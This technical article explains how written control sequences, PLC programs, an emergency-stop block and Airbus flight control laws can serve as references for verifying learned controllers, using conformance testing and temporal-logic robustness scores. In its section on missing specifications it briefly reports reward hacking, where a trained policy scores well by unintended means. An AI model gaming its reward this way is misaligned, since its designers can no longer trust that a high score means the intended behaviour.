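# Standardized control sequences as reference specifications for checking learned controllers

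## Control sequences, learned controllers and the idea of a reference

A control sequence is a written or programmed description of how equipment responds to measurements, operating modes and alarms. It specifies, for example, when a fan starts, how far a valve opens as a room warms up, or which pump stops when a tank is full. Engineers have written such descriptions for buildings, industrial plants and aircraft for decades, and some have gone through committee review, formal proof or government certification. More recently, researchers have built learned controllers, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training instead of written instructions. A learned controller may save energy or react faster, but nobody has specified in advance what it will do. An existing sequence, program or control law used to check it is called a reference. The evidence on whether references are adequate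 for this purpose is spread across building services, industrial automation and aviation.

### A feedback loop, and an air handler with many of them

ASHRAE's *Fundamentals of Control*, a handbook chapter from the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers, lists what every closed loop must contain: a sensor, a controller, and a controlled device that can change what the sensor reads. For a steam coil that warms a stream of air, the sensor measures the air temperature after the coil. The controller subtracts this measurement from the setpoint, the desired temperature, to get the error. It then adjusts the steam valve, which changes the air temperature, and the sensor measures the change. An outdoor thermostat that heats a building in proportion to the cold outside does not form a closed loop, because the indoor temperature has no effect on it.

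Most loops in buildings compute the valve position with the proportional–integral (PI) rule:

V = Kₚe + Kᵢ∫e dt + V₀

V is the controller's output, e the error and V₀ a fixed offset. The proportional term reacts to the present error, but with this term alone the system settles some way off the setpoint. The integral term keeps growing as long as the error lasts, so it moves the valve until the error is gone. An engineer has to tune the gains Kₚ and Kᵢ to the particular coil, valve and duct. Warm air takes time to reach the sensor, and the room then heats up only gradually, so gains that suit one building can make another oscillate even when the PI code is correct. Control engineers therefore distinguish the controller from the closed loop, which is the controller and the plant (the physical system under control) acting on each other over time.

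A real air handler has many loops. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model …* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026) describes the common arrangement in which one unit serves several rooms, or zones. The unit mixes outdoor air with air returning from the rooms and cools the mixture with a coil, and a fan pushes it through the ducts. A damper at each zone varies how much air enters, which is why the arrangement is called variable air volume (VAV). *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) sorts the loops into four families, which govern the mix of outdoor and return air, the supply-air temperature, the duct pressure, and the conditions in each zone. All the loops act on the same air. When a warm room's damper opens, the duct pressure drops, the other rooms get less air, the fan speeds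 up, and the coil has more air to cool.

*Baseline Control Systems in the Intelligent Building Agents Laboratory* (Pertzborn and Veronica, 2021), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates two levels of control. Supervisory control decides which of two chillers to run and chooses setpoints, such as how cold the water should be. Local control moves a valve until a temperature matches its setpoint. ASHRAE's *Design and Application of Controls* makes the same distinction and places two functions, start/stop and reset, outside the local loop. A reset is a rule that shifts a shared setpoint, for example by raising the duct pressure when many zones need more air. Good local loops do not by themselves make a good system. Pertzborn and Veronica give the example of an air handler that performs best on water at 1.7 °C, fed by a chiller that performs better when it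 makes water at 12.8 °C, a conflict that no valve loop can resolve.

### Codified practice in three industries

In buildings, the codified practice is a written text. Zhou's *The State of ASHRAE Guideline 36* recounts how mechanical engineers used to write short, vague specifications, often without access to the manufacturers' programming tools, while contractors copied sequences from earlier projects. ASHRAE published Guideline 36 in 2018 to replace these with standard sequences for air handlers, zone terminals and central plants. *Fast Lanes and On-Ramps* (Cheng, Eubanks and colleagues, 2026) describes the contents as "English-language descriptions", which fill more than 300 pages. A designer keeps the sections that match the equipment and deletes the rest. A programmer then interprets what remains and rewrites it in a manufacturer's own language, unless the manufacturer already supplies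 a library. ASHRAE (2026) approved an addendum to the 2024 edition in February, so a claim of agreement with Guideline 36 means little unless it names the edition.

Factories, waterworks and railways codify their practice in programs that run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that repeat one routine, the scan cycle, for as long as they have power. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes the steps of this cycle. The PLC first copies all its inputs into memory at once, so their values stay fixed while the program runs. It then runs the program from top to bottom and copies the results to the output modules that drive valves and motors. Finally, it handles network traffic and resets a watchdog timer. The cycle typically repeats every 1 to 100 milliseconds. Engineers write the programs in the languages of an international standard, IEC 61131-3.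 The most common is the ladder diagram, which is drawn as rungs of contacts and coils. Another, Structured Text, looks like the programming language Pascal.

The order of statements within a scan matters. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) explains that one assignment can affect later statements in the same scan, and that function blocks such as timers keep their state from one call to the next. Suppose one line switches a pump on when the tank is low, and a later line switches it off when an alarm sounds. If the tank is low and the alarm is sounding, the pump stays off, but it would run if the two lines were swapped. PLC programs are also convenient for proof, because each scan is a single step from inputs and stored state to outputs and new state. The program is then an exact description of what the controller will do, though that may not be what its engineers wanted.

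In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers sit between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. Airbus (2023) dates digital fly-by-wire on its airliners largely to the A320 of 1988. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1988) set extra rules for features of the A320 that existing airworthiness standards did not cover. The flight control law is the computation that turns stick movement into surface movement. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, in the Airbus A330's normal law the stick commands load factor, the g-force on the aircraft, in proportion to its deflection at any airspeed. With the stick centred, the aircraft holds 1 g and stays level. The law also limits bank, pitch, speed and the angle at which the wing meets the air, even at full stick deflection. As failures accumulate, the system switches from normal law to alternate law and finally to direct law, in which the surfaces follow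 the stick directly and no protections remain.

Boeing chose a different design for the 777, whose controls get heavier near a limit but let the pilot push through it. One argument for this design is that protections can also restrict manoeuvrability, as the FAA acknowledges in later special conditions. Two manufacturers have thus obtained certification for designs that differ on whether the pilot or the protections have final authority, so a reference taken from either one reflects a design choice as well as the physics.

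### Controllers that come from training

A reinforcement-learning controller learns a policy, a mapping from observations to actions, by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each step the policy, here a neural network, takes in measurements and outputs an action, and the simulator returns the next measurements and a number called the reward. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward. For an air handler, the reward might be minus the electricity used, minus a penalty for every degree a room is outside its comfort range, with the designer choosing the relative weight of the two. The result is a large set of network weights, and an engineer can't point to any of them as the rule for a damper.

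Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish four ways to connect such a policy to the plant. It can adjust the gains of an existing loop, or replace the loop and drive the valve itself. It can work together with model predictive control, a method that repeatedly optimises over predicted building responses and applies the first command. Or it can issue setpoints and schedules to unchanged loops. Pertzborn and Veronica describe this last arrangement for the learning agents in their laboratory. The choice affects how much there is to check, because a controller that drives the valve takes over the local loop's duties, and more of the reference then applies to it. A controller that only issues setpoints leaves the local loops in place, along with any limits engineers built into them.

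A language-model controller uses a large language model, a network trained to continue text, in the same position. In Shioda and colleagues' set-up, a program writes the zone temperatures, carbon dioxide levels, outdoor conditions, previous action and actuator limits into a prompt every five minutes of simulated time. The model outputs seven commands in a structured format, for four zone dampers, the outdoor-air damper, the chilled-water valve and the fan. A parser checks that the fields are present and within bounds before the simulation advances. This model drives the actuators directly, although simulated local loops still enforce the equipment limits; other researchers have used language models only to produce cooling setpoints. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) describes controllers of this type running a physical greenhouse rather than a simulation, some with access to a database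 or a prediction tool.

Shioda and colleagues caution that general training on text does not guarantee that a model understands a particular building, respects actuator limits or predicts what a command will do. The parser helps only with the limits. It will reject a damper position of 140 percent, but it will accept any position within the limits, even one that leaves a full meeting room short of fresh air.

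### The missing specification

To verify a controller, an engineer needs a statement of what the controller must do. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, observe that virtually all formal verification techniques assume this statement already exists, although writing it is tedious, error-prone manual work and a recognised bottleneck. The problem is worse for learned controllers, because the engineer who trains a network starts from a reward, whereas a PLC programmer presumably has some requirement in mind.

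A reward ranks behaviours by total score, so it is not a specification. Enough electricity saved by Friday will make up for a stuffy room on Tuesday, whereas a requirement would rule the stuffy room out. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem, reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score by means its designer never intended. Recorded demonstrations of good behaviour also provide no guarantees. A prompt can contain a plain sentence such as "keep carbon dioxide below the limit", but the model may not comply, and the sentence works as a requirement only if something outside the model checks it.

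A specification in the proper sense is true or false of a trace, the time-stamped record of measurements and commands. Manganaris and colleagues describe a notation for such statements, signal temporal logic, in which a ventilation requirement might read:

□(occupied ⇒ ◇₍₀,₁₀₎ outdoor airflow ≥ minimum)

In words, the requirement is that whenever the room is occupied, the outdoor airflow reaches its minimum within the next ten minutes. Someone has to think of each such requirement. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) lists 11 hand-written properties for a controller of hot steel rolling. Three concern safety, three the direction in which outputs should move, three whether outputs respond to the relevant inputs at all, and two whether the controller is deterministic and continuous. None requires the controller to ever make progress. A building with dozens of zones and half a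 dozen operating modes would presumably need a longer list.

Existing sequences seem to avoid much of that labour because they have already been written. According to ANSI's catalogue entry for *ASHRAE Guideline 36-2024*, the guideline includes functional tests to confirm that an installation follows it. Part of the guideline also exists in executable form. Berkeley Lab's *Overview about Control Description Language and ASHRAE Standard 231P* presents a language for control logic, a library of Guideline 36 sequences written in that language, and a workflow that ends with testing the installed controls against the original specification. PLC programs are executable from the start, and flight control laws have passed certification.

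Engineers wrote these documents to get conventional controllers built, which complicates their use as references for learned ones. The documents mix requirement clauses, which state what must hold whatever the method, with method clauses, which state how to compute a command. Tuning values are scattered through both. A learned controller departs from the method clauses by design.

### Imitation, requirements and fallback

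Suppose a learned controller sets the duct pressure for an air handler, and the reference is a published sequence that does this with a reset rule. An engineer can treat the sequence as a model to imitate and measure how closely the controller's setpoints match those the rule would have produced. Every clause that prescribes a method then counts in the comparison. Close agreement is reassuring to the extent that the rule is good, but a perfect copy saves no energy compared with the rule and repeats its mistakes. Imitation makes most sense where the learned controller has some other advantage, such as being smaller or faster than the original.

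Alternatively, the engineer can use the sequence as a source of requirements. For example, the engineer can extract the statement that occupied zones receive their minimum outdoor air and check that the controller satisfies it, while leaving the controller free to set any pressure. A controller may pass this test without ever matching the sequence's pressure rule, and a network that matches the rule in 99 states out of 100 may still give a room too little air in the last one. This approach can miss requirements that the sequence leaves unwritten. If the old rule moves the pressure in small steps, its writers had no reason to forbid swings from one extreme to the other every five minutes, which their rule could not produce but a neural network can.

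The remaining use of a published sequence is as a fallback controller. The learned controller runs the plant while a monitor checks requirements on the trace as it unfolds, and the sequence takes over when a requirement fails or is about to. (A safety filter is a milder option, which alters or blocks single commands so that stated limits hold.) This arrangement works without comparing the learned controller with the sequence, provided the monitor trips early enough and the fallback can cope with the state it inherits. Even a plain PI loop can fail to cope because of integral windup. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe how the integral term keeps growing when a loop runs without control of its valve, so that the loop overshoots when it regains control. A fallback loop left running while a neural network controls the valve is exposed to the same problem unless someone disables or resets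 it.

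## What the published sequences and control laws require

Whether a document can serve as a model to imitate, a source of requirements or a fallback depends largely on how it is phrased. Its requirement clauses differ from its methods and tuning values because only they could still be true or false of the trace of a controller that computes its commands in an entirely different way. In the published texts, these types often share a sentence, and sometimes the requirement is only the unstated reason for a method.

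### Trim and respond

Guideline 36 resets many of its shared setpoints, such as duct pressure and hot-water temperature, with one rule called trim and respond. Low duct pressure saves fan energy, but if it drops too far, some rooms get too little air. The rule therefore lowers ("trims") the pressure setpoint in small steps until enough zones send requests, and then raises it ("responds"). An ASHRAE (2024) addendum describes a request as a way for a zone to indicate a need to the equipment that supplies it. In the guideline's worked example, a zone sends a request when its damper is more than 95 percent open and stops when the damper drops below 85 percent.

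The default values for duct pressure appear in another addendum, in which ASHRAE (2024) revised the rule's tables. While the fan is off, the setpoint is 120 Pa. Ten minutes after the fan starts, the rule becomes active, and every two minutes it changes the setpoint by

ΔP = −12 Pa, if R ≤ I

ΔP = 15 Pa × (R − I), but at most 32 Pa, if R > I

R is the number of requests, and I is the number the rule ignores so that one or two problem rooms can't keep the pressure high for the whole building. The setpoint must stay between 25 Pa and a maximum that engineers determine for each duct system.

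For example, an air handler with 20 zones ignores two requests by default. If the setpoint is 120 Pa and five requests arrive, three of them count. At 15 Pa each, they would raise the setpoint by 45 Pa, but the cap limits the increase to 32 Pa, so the setpoint rises to 152 Pa. If only two requests remain two minutes later, the setpoint drops to 140 Pa.

With the same numbers, the 2018 edition gives a net rise of 20 Pa, because its rule trimmed at every step and added the response on top. ASHRAE (2019) changed the rule to either trim or respond, but not both, because a trim and a response of equal size could cancel out and leave the setpoint stuck. The default number of ignored requests also used to be two, which designers seldom changed; since 2024 it has been 10 percent of the zones. In a building with 60 zones, the rule now ignores six requests, so five requests lower the setpoint by 12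 Pa. The same five requests can therefore change the setpoint by +20, +32 or −12 Pa. Anyone testing imitation has to fix the edition, the number of zones and the tuned values before judging any pressure wrong.

All of this describes a method and how to tune it. The closest it comes to a requirement is the instruction that the values "shall be tuned to provide stable control", but the addendum does not define a measure of stability. According to the notes on the worked example, a slow cycle is characteristic of a robust loop, and the setpoint should rest only at its minimum or maximum, so "stable" does not have its everyday meaning here. A monitor that treated steady cycling as a fault would therefore flag the guideline's own rule. A neural network that found a suitable pressure and held it would score badly on how closely it imitates that rule, even though it might serve the rooms better.

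The guideline gives the rule's purpose, which is that the system should tend toward minimum pressure and respond rapidly when demand increases. With a numerical definition of "rapidly", that sentence could be used to evaluate almost any pressure controller. But it is in the worked example, which ASHRAE labels informative, so an installation can conform to the guideline without reference to it.

### Minimum air and the freeze clause

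An occupied room needs a certain flow of outdoor air however the controller works. The required flow comes from outside Guideline 36, in many buildings from ASHRAE's ventilation standard 62.1. But Guideline 36 often expresses this need as rules for running particular equipment. ASHRAE (2024), for example, revised the clause for one type of zone terminal that has its own small fan. In occupied mode, if the zone is in cooling or in the deadband between heating and cooling, the fan runs when the airflow from the central unit has been below the zone's minimum for one minute. It stops when that airflow has exceeded the minimum by 10 percent for three minutes.

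A learned controller that keeps the central air above the minimum by opening the damper wider never triggers this fan rule, so it complies trivially. That is reasonable, since the room gets enough air. The same clause also requires the fan to run whenever the zone's state is heating, which Guideline 36 defines as the output of the zone's heating loop being above zero. A neural network that commands the damper and the heating valve directly may have no heating loop, in which case this requirement has no clear meaning. An engineer who wants to keep it has to redefine "heating" in terms that any controller's trace contains, such as an open heating valve.

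Freeze protection mixes the types more thoroughly. Water standing in a coil can freeze and burst it when very cold air passes over, so the guideline sets out escalating responses. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Buildings Controls OBC ASHRAE G36 AHUs MultiZone VAV*, the documentation of a software version of the air-handler sequence, counts three stages. OpenModelica's *Freeze protection sequence for multizone air handling unit* gives the thresholds from the guideline's text of May 2020:

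- Stage one starts when the supply air has been below 4.4 °C for five minutes. The controller asks the heating plant for hot water, moves the outdoor-air damper to its minimum position and adjusts the heating coil to keep the supply air at 6 °C or above. The stage ends once the air has been above 7 °C for five minutes.
- Stage two starts when the supply air has been below 3.3 °C for five minutes. The controller shuts the outdoor-air dampers completely for one hour.
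- Stage three starts on a signal from a freezestat, a low-temperature safety switch, if the unit has one. It also starts after 15 minutes below 3.3 °C or five minutes below 1 °C. The controller stops the fans, and after a shutdown on temperature an operator has to reset the unit.

Keeping the supply air at 6 °C or above is a requirement that could apply to any controller. Shutting the dampers for an hour is a method, but an engineer who extracts requirements can't simply discard it, because it also gives freeze protection priority over minimum ventilation. The building gets no outdoor air through the unit during that hour. In the single-zone version of the clause, OpenModelica's *Freeze protection sequence for single zone air handling unit* adds an alarm for the interrupted minimum ventilation and a return to the previous stage afterwards. A monitor built only from the ventilation minimum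 would report a violation during that hour, even if the Guideline 36 installation were operating correctly. The extracted ventilation requirement therefore needs an exception that is found only in the method.

The single-zone version has the same limits as the multizone version, 40 °F and 38 °F, but rounds them to 4 °C and 3 °C. If a programmer takes the metric figures literally, supply air at 4.2 °C for five minutes triggers stage one under the multizone text but not under the single-zone text.

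A controller can also satisfy the stage-one clause and still freeze a coil. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Example Application* tested sequences from the 2016 review draft in a simulated Chicago office floor, with outdoor temperatures lowered by 10 °C. On two winter days, the mixture of outdoor and return air fell below freezing before it reached the heating coil, because the outdoor damper was open for fresh air. The clause would not have been triggered, since its sensor measures the air after the coil. The laboratory recommended another sensor directly after the heating coil, with a threshold of 4 °C. The engineer's concern is the water in the pipe, but the written requirement is based on a more convenient measurement. Under the familiar sequence, meeting the requirement may usually protect the water too, but a learned controller that finds unusual combinations of damper and valve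 positions could meet it and still let the water freeze.

As noted earlier, a conventional sequence may never forbid the violent swings a neural network can produce. One general clause in the same draft is relevant to this gap. It requires that the output of every control loop be "capable of being limited" to a maximum rate of change, by default 25 percent per minute. This limit on actuator movement would be easy to apply to a learned controller. Read strictly, however, the clause requires only that the limit be available, and the 25 percent is a tuning value. The laboratory left the limit out of its own implementation on the grounds that the added delay can make loops harder to tune.

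### From English to connected blocks

*Modelica Meets ASHRAE*, by Wetter, Chen and colleagues, describes the Control Description Language (CDL), a small subset of Modelica, which is a language for simulating physical systems. They developed CDL to replace the designer's written specification, typically 20 to 50 pages of untested English, with one a computer can run.

A CDL program is a diagram of blocks and connections. Elementary blocks perform simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and nobody may alter them. Composite blocks contain other blocks, so an engineer can build a zone controller out of timers, comparisons and loops, and an air-handler sequence out of larger blocks. Each connection carries a value of a declared type, such as a real number or a true/false signal. The language, which ASHRAE lists as Standard 231, includes a model of computation, which sets when each block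 runs and when its output reaches the next block.

These rules remove an ambiguity that PLC programs resolve by line order, as in the earlier pump example. In CDL, every input takes its value from exactly one output, so the low-tank signal and the alarm cannot both command the pump. The engineer has to combine the signals in another block, which makes the alarm's priority visible in the diagram.

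Trim and respond becomes a block that takes the requests and the fan status as inputs and outputs the pressure setpoint. The 12, 15 and 32 Pa become parameters of the block, which separates tuning values from the method more clearly than the English text does. The standard also defines an exchange format that holds one sequence as configured after the designer has chosen sensors and equipment. That file is a much better reference than the whole guideline for checking a controller in a particular building.

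Translating the English into code can still go wrong, as Wetter and colleagues found with the rules for staging a heating or cooling plant, where each stage is a set of machines that run together. Under the written rules, the plant skips any unavailable stage during staging events, and when the current stage becomes unavailable, it moves to the next higher available one. The programmers merged these into a single condition that moved the plant to the next stage if a stage was unavailable. If the plant is in stage 1, stage 2 is unavailable, and a command arrives to stage up, a time plot shows the plant going straight to stage 3, as it should. But the program enters stage 2 for zero time, which is enough to trigger the whole start-up sequence for machines that are out of service. The error arose because "when" in the second rule referred to a single event, and the programmers had coded it as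 a lasting state. The fix was to write the logic as a finite state machine, an explicit list of states and permitted transitions.

Other gaps showed up only when a program ran against a simulated building. In the *Example Application*, a zone's airflow setpoint jumped back and forth where the 2016 draft prescribed a hard switch. The laboratory's programmers required the heating signal to stay above 0.05 for five minutes before the switch takes effect, a sensible condition that the guideline's committee did not write. Anyone who compares a learned controller with such a program is comparing it partly with the programmers' additions.

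A program that follows a published sequence exactly also reproduces its mistakes. ASHRAE (2024) corrected night setback logic that ended the mode only after zones passed their setback setpoints, even though the zones were controlling to those same setpoints. A program that followed the original wording would never have left the mode. ASHRAE (2024) also corrected logic that could generate requests when the associated loop or valve was not above 95 percent.

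CDL specifies a control method exactly, which makes it a better reference for imitation and fallback, but it helps much less with specifying requirements. Manufacturers may implement an elementary block in any language, provided that the same inputs, parameters and stored states give the same outputs. A neural network that reproduced the trim-and-respond block's outputs would therefore be an acceptable version of it, but a network with different outputs would not, even if it ventilated every room with less fan power. CDL's basic vocabulary doesn't distinguish outputs that protect people or equipment from those that merely follow the committee's preferred calculation.

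### An emergency stop as a state diagram

Some references in industrial automation consist almost entirely of requirements. PLCopen, an association of automation companies and users, publishes standard function blocks for machine safety, each with defined inputs and outputs and a state diagram. Its emergency-stop block, SF_EmergencyStop, has one essential output, a signal that permits the machine to run.

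The block's main input is true while the emergency button is released. With the usual wiring, a pressed button or a broken wire makes it false. After activation, the block waits for the button circuit to be closed and then, in the default setting, for an operator to press reset. It then enters the only state in which its output is true. Pressing the emergency button makes the output false. After the button is released, the output stays false while the block waits for the reset signal to change from false to true. If the reset signal is already true when this wait begins, perhaps because someone has taped the reset button down, the block enters an error state and the output stays false.

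An engineer can check all of this on a trace without knowing how the machine computes its speed or position. Two statements cover most of it: the output is never true while the emergency input is false, and after a stop the output stays false until a fresh reset. The second statement depends on history, so the monitor must record that a stop occurred. The block would still determine whether the motor had permission to run, whatever motor command a language-model controller proposed.

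Two settings allow the block to reset automatically, one at start-up and one after the button is released. They change what the block guarantees, since a machine with automatic reset may start moving as soon as someone pulls the button out. A reference that names the block without its settings is therefore incomplete. The block does not determine whether a conveyor should brake or coast to a halt, or whether the learned controller's commands were good before the button was pressed.

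### The edges of the flight envelope

Like the emergency stop, the limits in an aircraft's envelope protection constrain the result but not how the controller computes it. In the A330's normal law, the system keeps the load factor between −1 g and 2.5 g with the flaps retracted, and between 0 and 2 g with them extended. It keeps pitch between 15° nose-down and 30° nose-up, with a lower nose-up limit at low speed. It limits bank to 67° with the stick held fully over, and if the pilot releases the stick while the aircraft is banked beyond 33°, the aircraft rolls back to 33°.

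Some of these numbers follow from one another. In a level turn the wings must support the weight with only the vertical part of their lift, so the load factor is

n = 1 / cos φ

where φ is the bank angle. At 2.5 g this gives a bank of about 66°, close to the limit of 67°. The angle of attack, at which the wing meets the air, has no such single figure, because the stalling angle varies with flap setting and speed. Above a certain threshold the stick commands angle of attack directly, and full back stick gives a maximum just short of the stall.

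The limits depend on the law in force. In alternate law the load-factor limit remains, but the pitch limit disappears. The aircraft no longer enforces a hard limit on angle of attack. Instead, it tends to lower its nose at low speed, and the pilot can override this. One version of alternate law keeps the bank limit and another drops it. In direct law none of the limits applies. A monitor for a learned flight controller therefore needs the mode as an input, as well as the attitude. Its designers also need to decide whether the learned controller may use the looser limits of a degraded mode, which exist because sensors or computers have failed and the system can no longer enforce the tighter ones reliably.

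Regulators also care that the pilot can still maneuver, not only that bank has an upper limit. In special conditions for later Airbus airliners, the FAA required that the protections leave the pilot at least 2.5 g with the flaps retracted and not prevent bank angles up to 65°. A neural network that never let the aircraft bank beyond 40° would pass every check against the 67° limit, but it would fail the FAA's condition and might keep a pilot from turning hard enough to avoid another aircraft. Someone who read only the control law could easily miss this requirement, because the existing law satisfies it without stating it.

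The rule that the stick commands load factor is harder to classify as a method or a requirement. To an engineer, it is one of several methods of flying an aircraft, and Boeing's 777 uses a different one. But pilots train on it and rely on it, so it becomes a requirement for a learned controller placed between an A330 pilot and the control surfaces. It doesn't apply to an autonomous controller with no pilot.

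### Clauses by type

The table sorts examples from the three industries by what they could contribute to checking a controller that works differently from the reference.

| Clause | Type | Could it judge a controller that works differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Every two minutes, trim the duct-pressure setpoint or raise it according to requests (Guideline 36) | Method | No. It measures imitation only |
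| Trim 12 Pa, respond 15 Pa per request, cap 32 Pa, ignore 10 percent of zones | Tuning values | No |
| Keep the duct-pressure setpoint at or below the system's maximum | Requirement with a site-specific number | Yes, once engineers have set the number |
| Run the terminal fan when central air is below the zone's minimum for one minute | Method serving a requirement | Yes, after rewriting it as a minimum airflow |
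| In freeze stage one, keep supply air at 6 °C or above | Requirement | Yes, though coil water may freeze while supply air is warm enough |
| In freeze stage two, shut the outdoor-air dampers for one hour | Method, and an exception to minimum ventilation | Only in part: it shows which requirement gives way |
| Allow a limit on the rate of change of loop outputs, default 25 percent per minute (2016 draft) | Requirement with a tuning value | Yes, if engineers choose to enforce a limit |
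| After an emergency stop, withhold permission to run until a fresh reset (PLCopen) | Requirement, given manual reset | Yes, with a monitor that remembers the stop |
| Keep load factor between −1 g and 2.5 g with flaps retracted (A330 normal law) | Requirement tied to a mode | Yes, if the monitor knows the mode |
| Stick deflection commands load factor (A330 normal law) | Method, or a requirement where a pilot relies on it | Only with a pilot at the controls |
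| Do not prevent bank angles up to 65° (FAA special conditions) | Requirement | Yes, and it catches controllers that are too cautious |

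## Theory: four ways to check a controller against a reference

After sorting a reference into requirements, methods and tuning values, an engineer must decide how to check a learned controller against it. The engineer can require the controller to reproduce the reference's outputs, satisfy formulas taken from its requirements, stay within a fixed distance of its commands, or run with the reference as a backup. These checks guarantee different things, and a controller can pass one while failing another.

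### Equal outputs, or nearly equal

Two controllers are exactly equivalent if the same inputs always produce the same outputs. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) proves this for pairs of programs. Each pair consists of a monitor written in Copilot, a language NASA engineers use to monitor experimental vehicles, and the C program that Copilot's compiler generates from it. One example is a thermostat that averages five temperature readings and signals for heat when the average is below 18 °C. The verification tool steps through both programs together and proves that their memories still correspond after each step. This is feasible because the compiler gives both programs nearly the same structure. A neural network has no counterpart to the rungs of a ladder diagram, so an engineer can't match the network to the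 diagram step by step.

The definition also implies that a perfect copy of the reference saves no energy compared with it. If both controllers ran the same building on the same day, their first commands would be equal, so the next measurements would be equal, so the second commands would be equal, and so on. The two traces would be identical, and the controllers would use the same amount of energy. A controller that uses less energy than the reference must therefore have behaved differently, so it fails this test.

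Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, loosen the comparison with two tolerances, τ for time and ε for value. Traces y and y′ are close if

for every time t there is a time s with |t − s| < τ and |y(t) − y′(s)| < ε

and the same holds with y and y′ exchanged. If the equipment has modes, the two samples must also come after the same number of mode changes. Exact equality is the limiting case in which both tolerances are zero. The time tolerance matters because clocks drift and computers differ in speed. Suppose a duct-pressure setpoint drops from 152 to 140 Pa one minute late. An instant-by-instant comparison finds an error of 12 Pa during that minute, but with a τ of two minutes, the late trace passes even if ε is only 1 Pa.

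Two systems conform if their traces are close for every starting condition and every input. Nobody can test every combination, so Abbas and colleagues search for a counterexample, which is a pair of traces that differ too much. They run both systems from the same start with the same inputs, and an optimiser varies the start and the inputs to drive the traces apart. A counterexample proves that the systems do not conform, but if the search finds none, the engineer has only probabilistic evidence that they do.

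*Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) gives a statistical version. An engineer makes k paired runs, records the largest distance between the two traces in each, and sorts these distances from smallest to largest. If δ is the acceptable chance of failure, the bound is the distance at position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 19 runs and a δ of 5 percent, the bound is the largest of the 19 distances, and the next run will stay within it with a probability of at least 95 percent. This holds only if the next run comes from the same distribution of weather, occupancy and faults as the first 19.

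The benefit of closeness is that results about the reference carry over. Let C be a measure of performance that changes by at most H times the distance between two traces. Then, for traces within ε of each other,

|C(y) − C(y′)| ≤ Hε

Qin and colleagues use this to show that if the reference scores at least c, the other controller scores at least c − Hε. The same inequality also limits how much the other controller can improve on the reference. If C is energy use, a controller within ε of the reference can save at most Hε, so a tighter tolerance strengthens the guarantee but reduces the maximum saving.

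Wang, Bonakdarpoor and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, define "conformance" differently. They count two systems as conformant if both satisfy the same specifications, and on that basis they compare a predictive lane-keeping controller with a neural one by how long each takes to settle. Qin and colleagues object to definitions based on equal rates of satisfaction, because two systems can meet a specification equally often while behaving completely differently. Allowing different behavior is a defect if the aim is imitation, but it makes the definition useful for checking a learned controller that is supposed to improve on its reference.

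### Requirements with a score

Signal temporal logic, which appeared briefly in the ventilation example, builds formulas from inequalities on measured signals:

φ ::= h(x) ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | φ Uᵢ ψ

The symbols mean "not", "and" and "until", and i is a time interval. The formula φ Uᵢ ψ requires φ to hold until ψ becomes true at some time within i. "Eventually", ◇ᵢφ, is short for true Uᵢ φ, and "always", □ᵢφ, means that φ holds throughout i.

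Each formula also has a robustness score, ρ. It is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if the trace violates it. According to *RTAMT* (2025), which presents a software library for monitoring such formulas, the score measures how far the signal would have to change to reverse the verdict. The rules are short:

- An inequality h(x) ≥ 0 scores h(x), and "not" reverses the sign.
- "φ and ψ" scores the lower of the two scores.
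- "Always" takes the lowest score in the interval, and "eventually" takes the highest.
- "φ implies ψ" means "not φ, or ψ", so it scores the higher of −ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ).

Guideline 36's stage-one freeze clause, which requires supply air of 6 °C or above after five minutes below 4.4 °C, has no deadline for reaching 6 °C, so whoever translates it must add one. Allowing five minutes for recovery, and checking the five minutes after that, gives

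□(□₍₀,₅₎ T < 4.4 ⇒ □₍₁₀,₁₅₎ T ≥ 6)

where T is the supply-air temperature and the times are in minutes. The invented trace below compares two controllers that start with the same cold air. The reference moves the outdoor-air damper to its minimum, here 15 percent, when stage one starts at minute 5. The learned controller leaves the damper at 30 percent and opens the heating valve further instead.

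| Minute | Supply air, reference (°C) | Supply air, learned (°C) | Damper, reference (%) | Damper, learned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 30 | 30 |
| 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 15 | 30 |
| 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 15 | 30 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 15 | 30 |
| 12.5 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 15 | 30 |
| 15 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 15 | 30 |

The learned controller fails the imitation test if the damper tolerances are three minutes and five percentage points. At minute 15 its damper is at 30 percent, while the reference's damper has been at 15 percent for ten minutes.

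The formula gives the opposite result. For a start at minute 0, the first three samples are below 4.4 °C by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 °C, so the condition "below 4.4 °C for five minutes" scores 0.2. The last three samples are above 6 °C by 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 °C, so the conclusion scores 0.6. The implication scores the higher of −0.2 and 0.6, which is 0.6. For every later start, the air does not stay below 4.4 °C for five minutes, and the implication scores at least 0.8. The outer "always" takes the lowest of these values, so the learned controller scores 0.6. The reference scores only 0.1 because it holds the air just above its limit.

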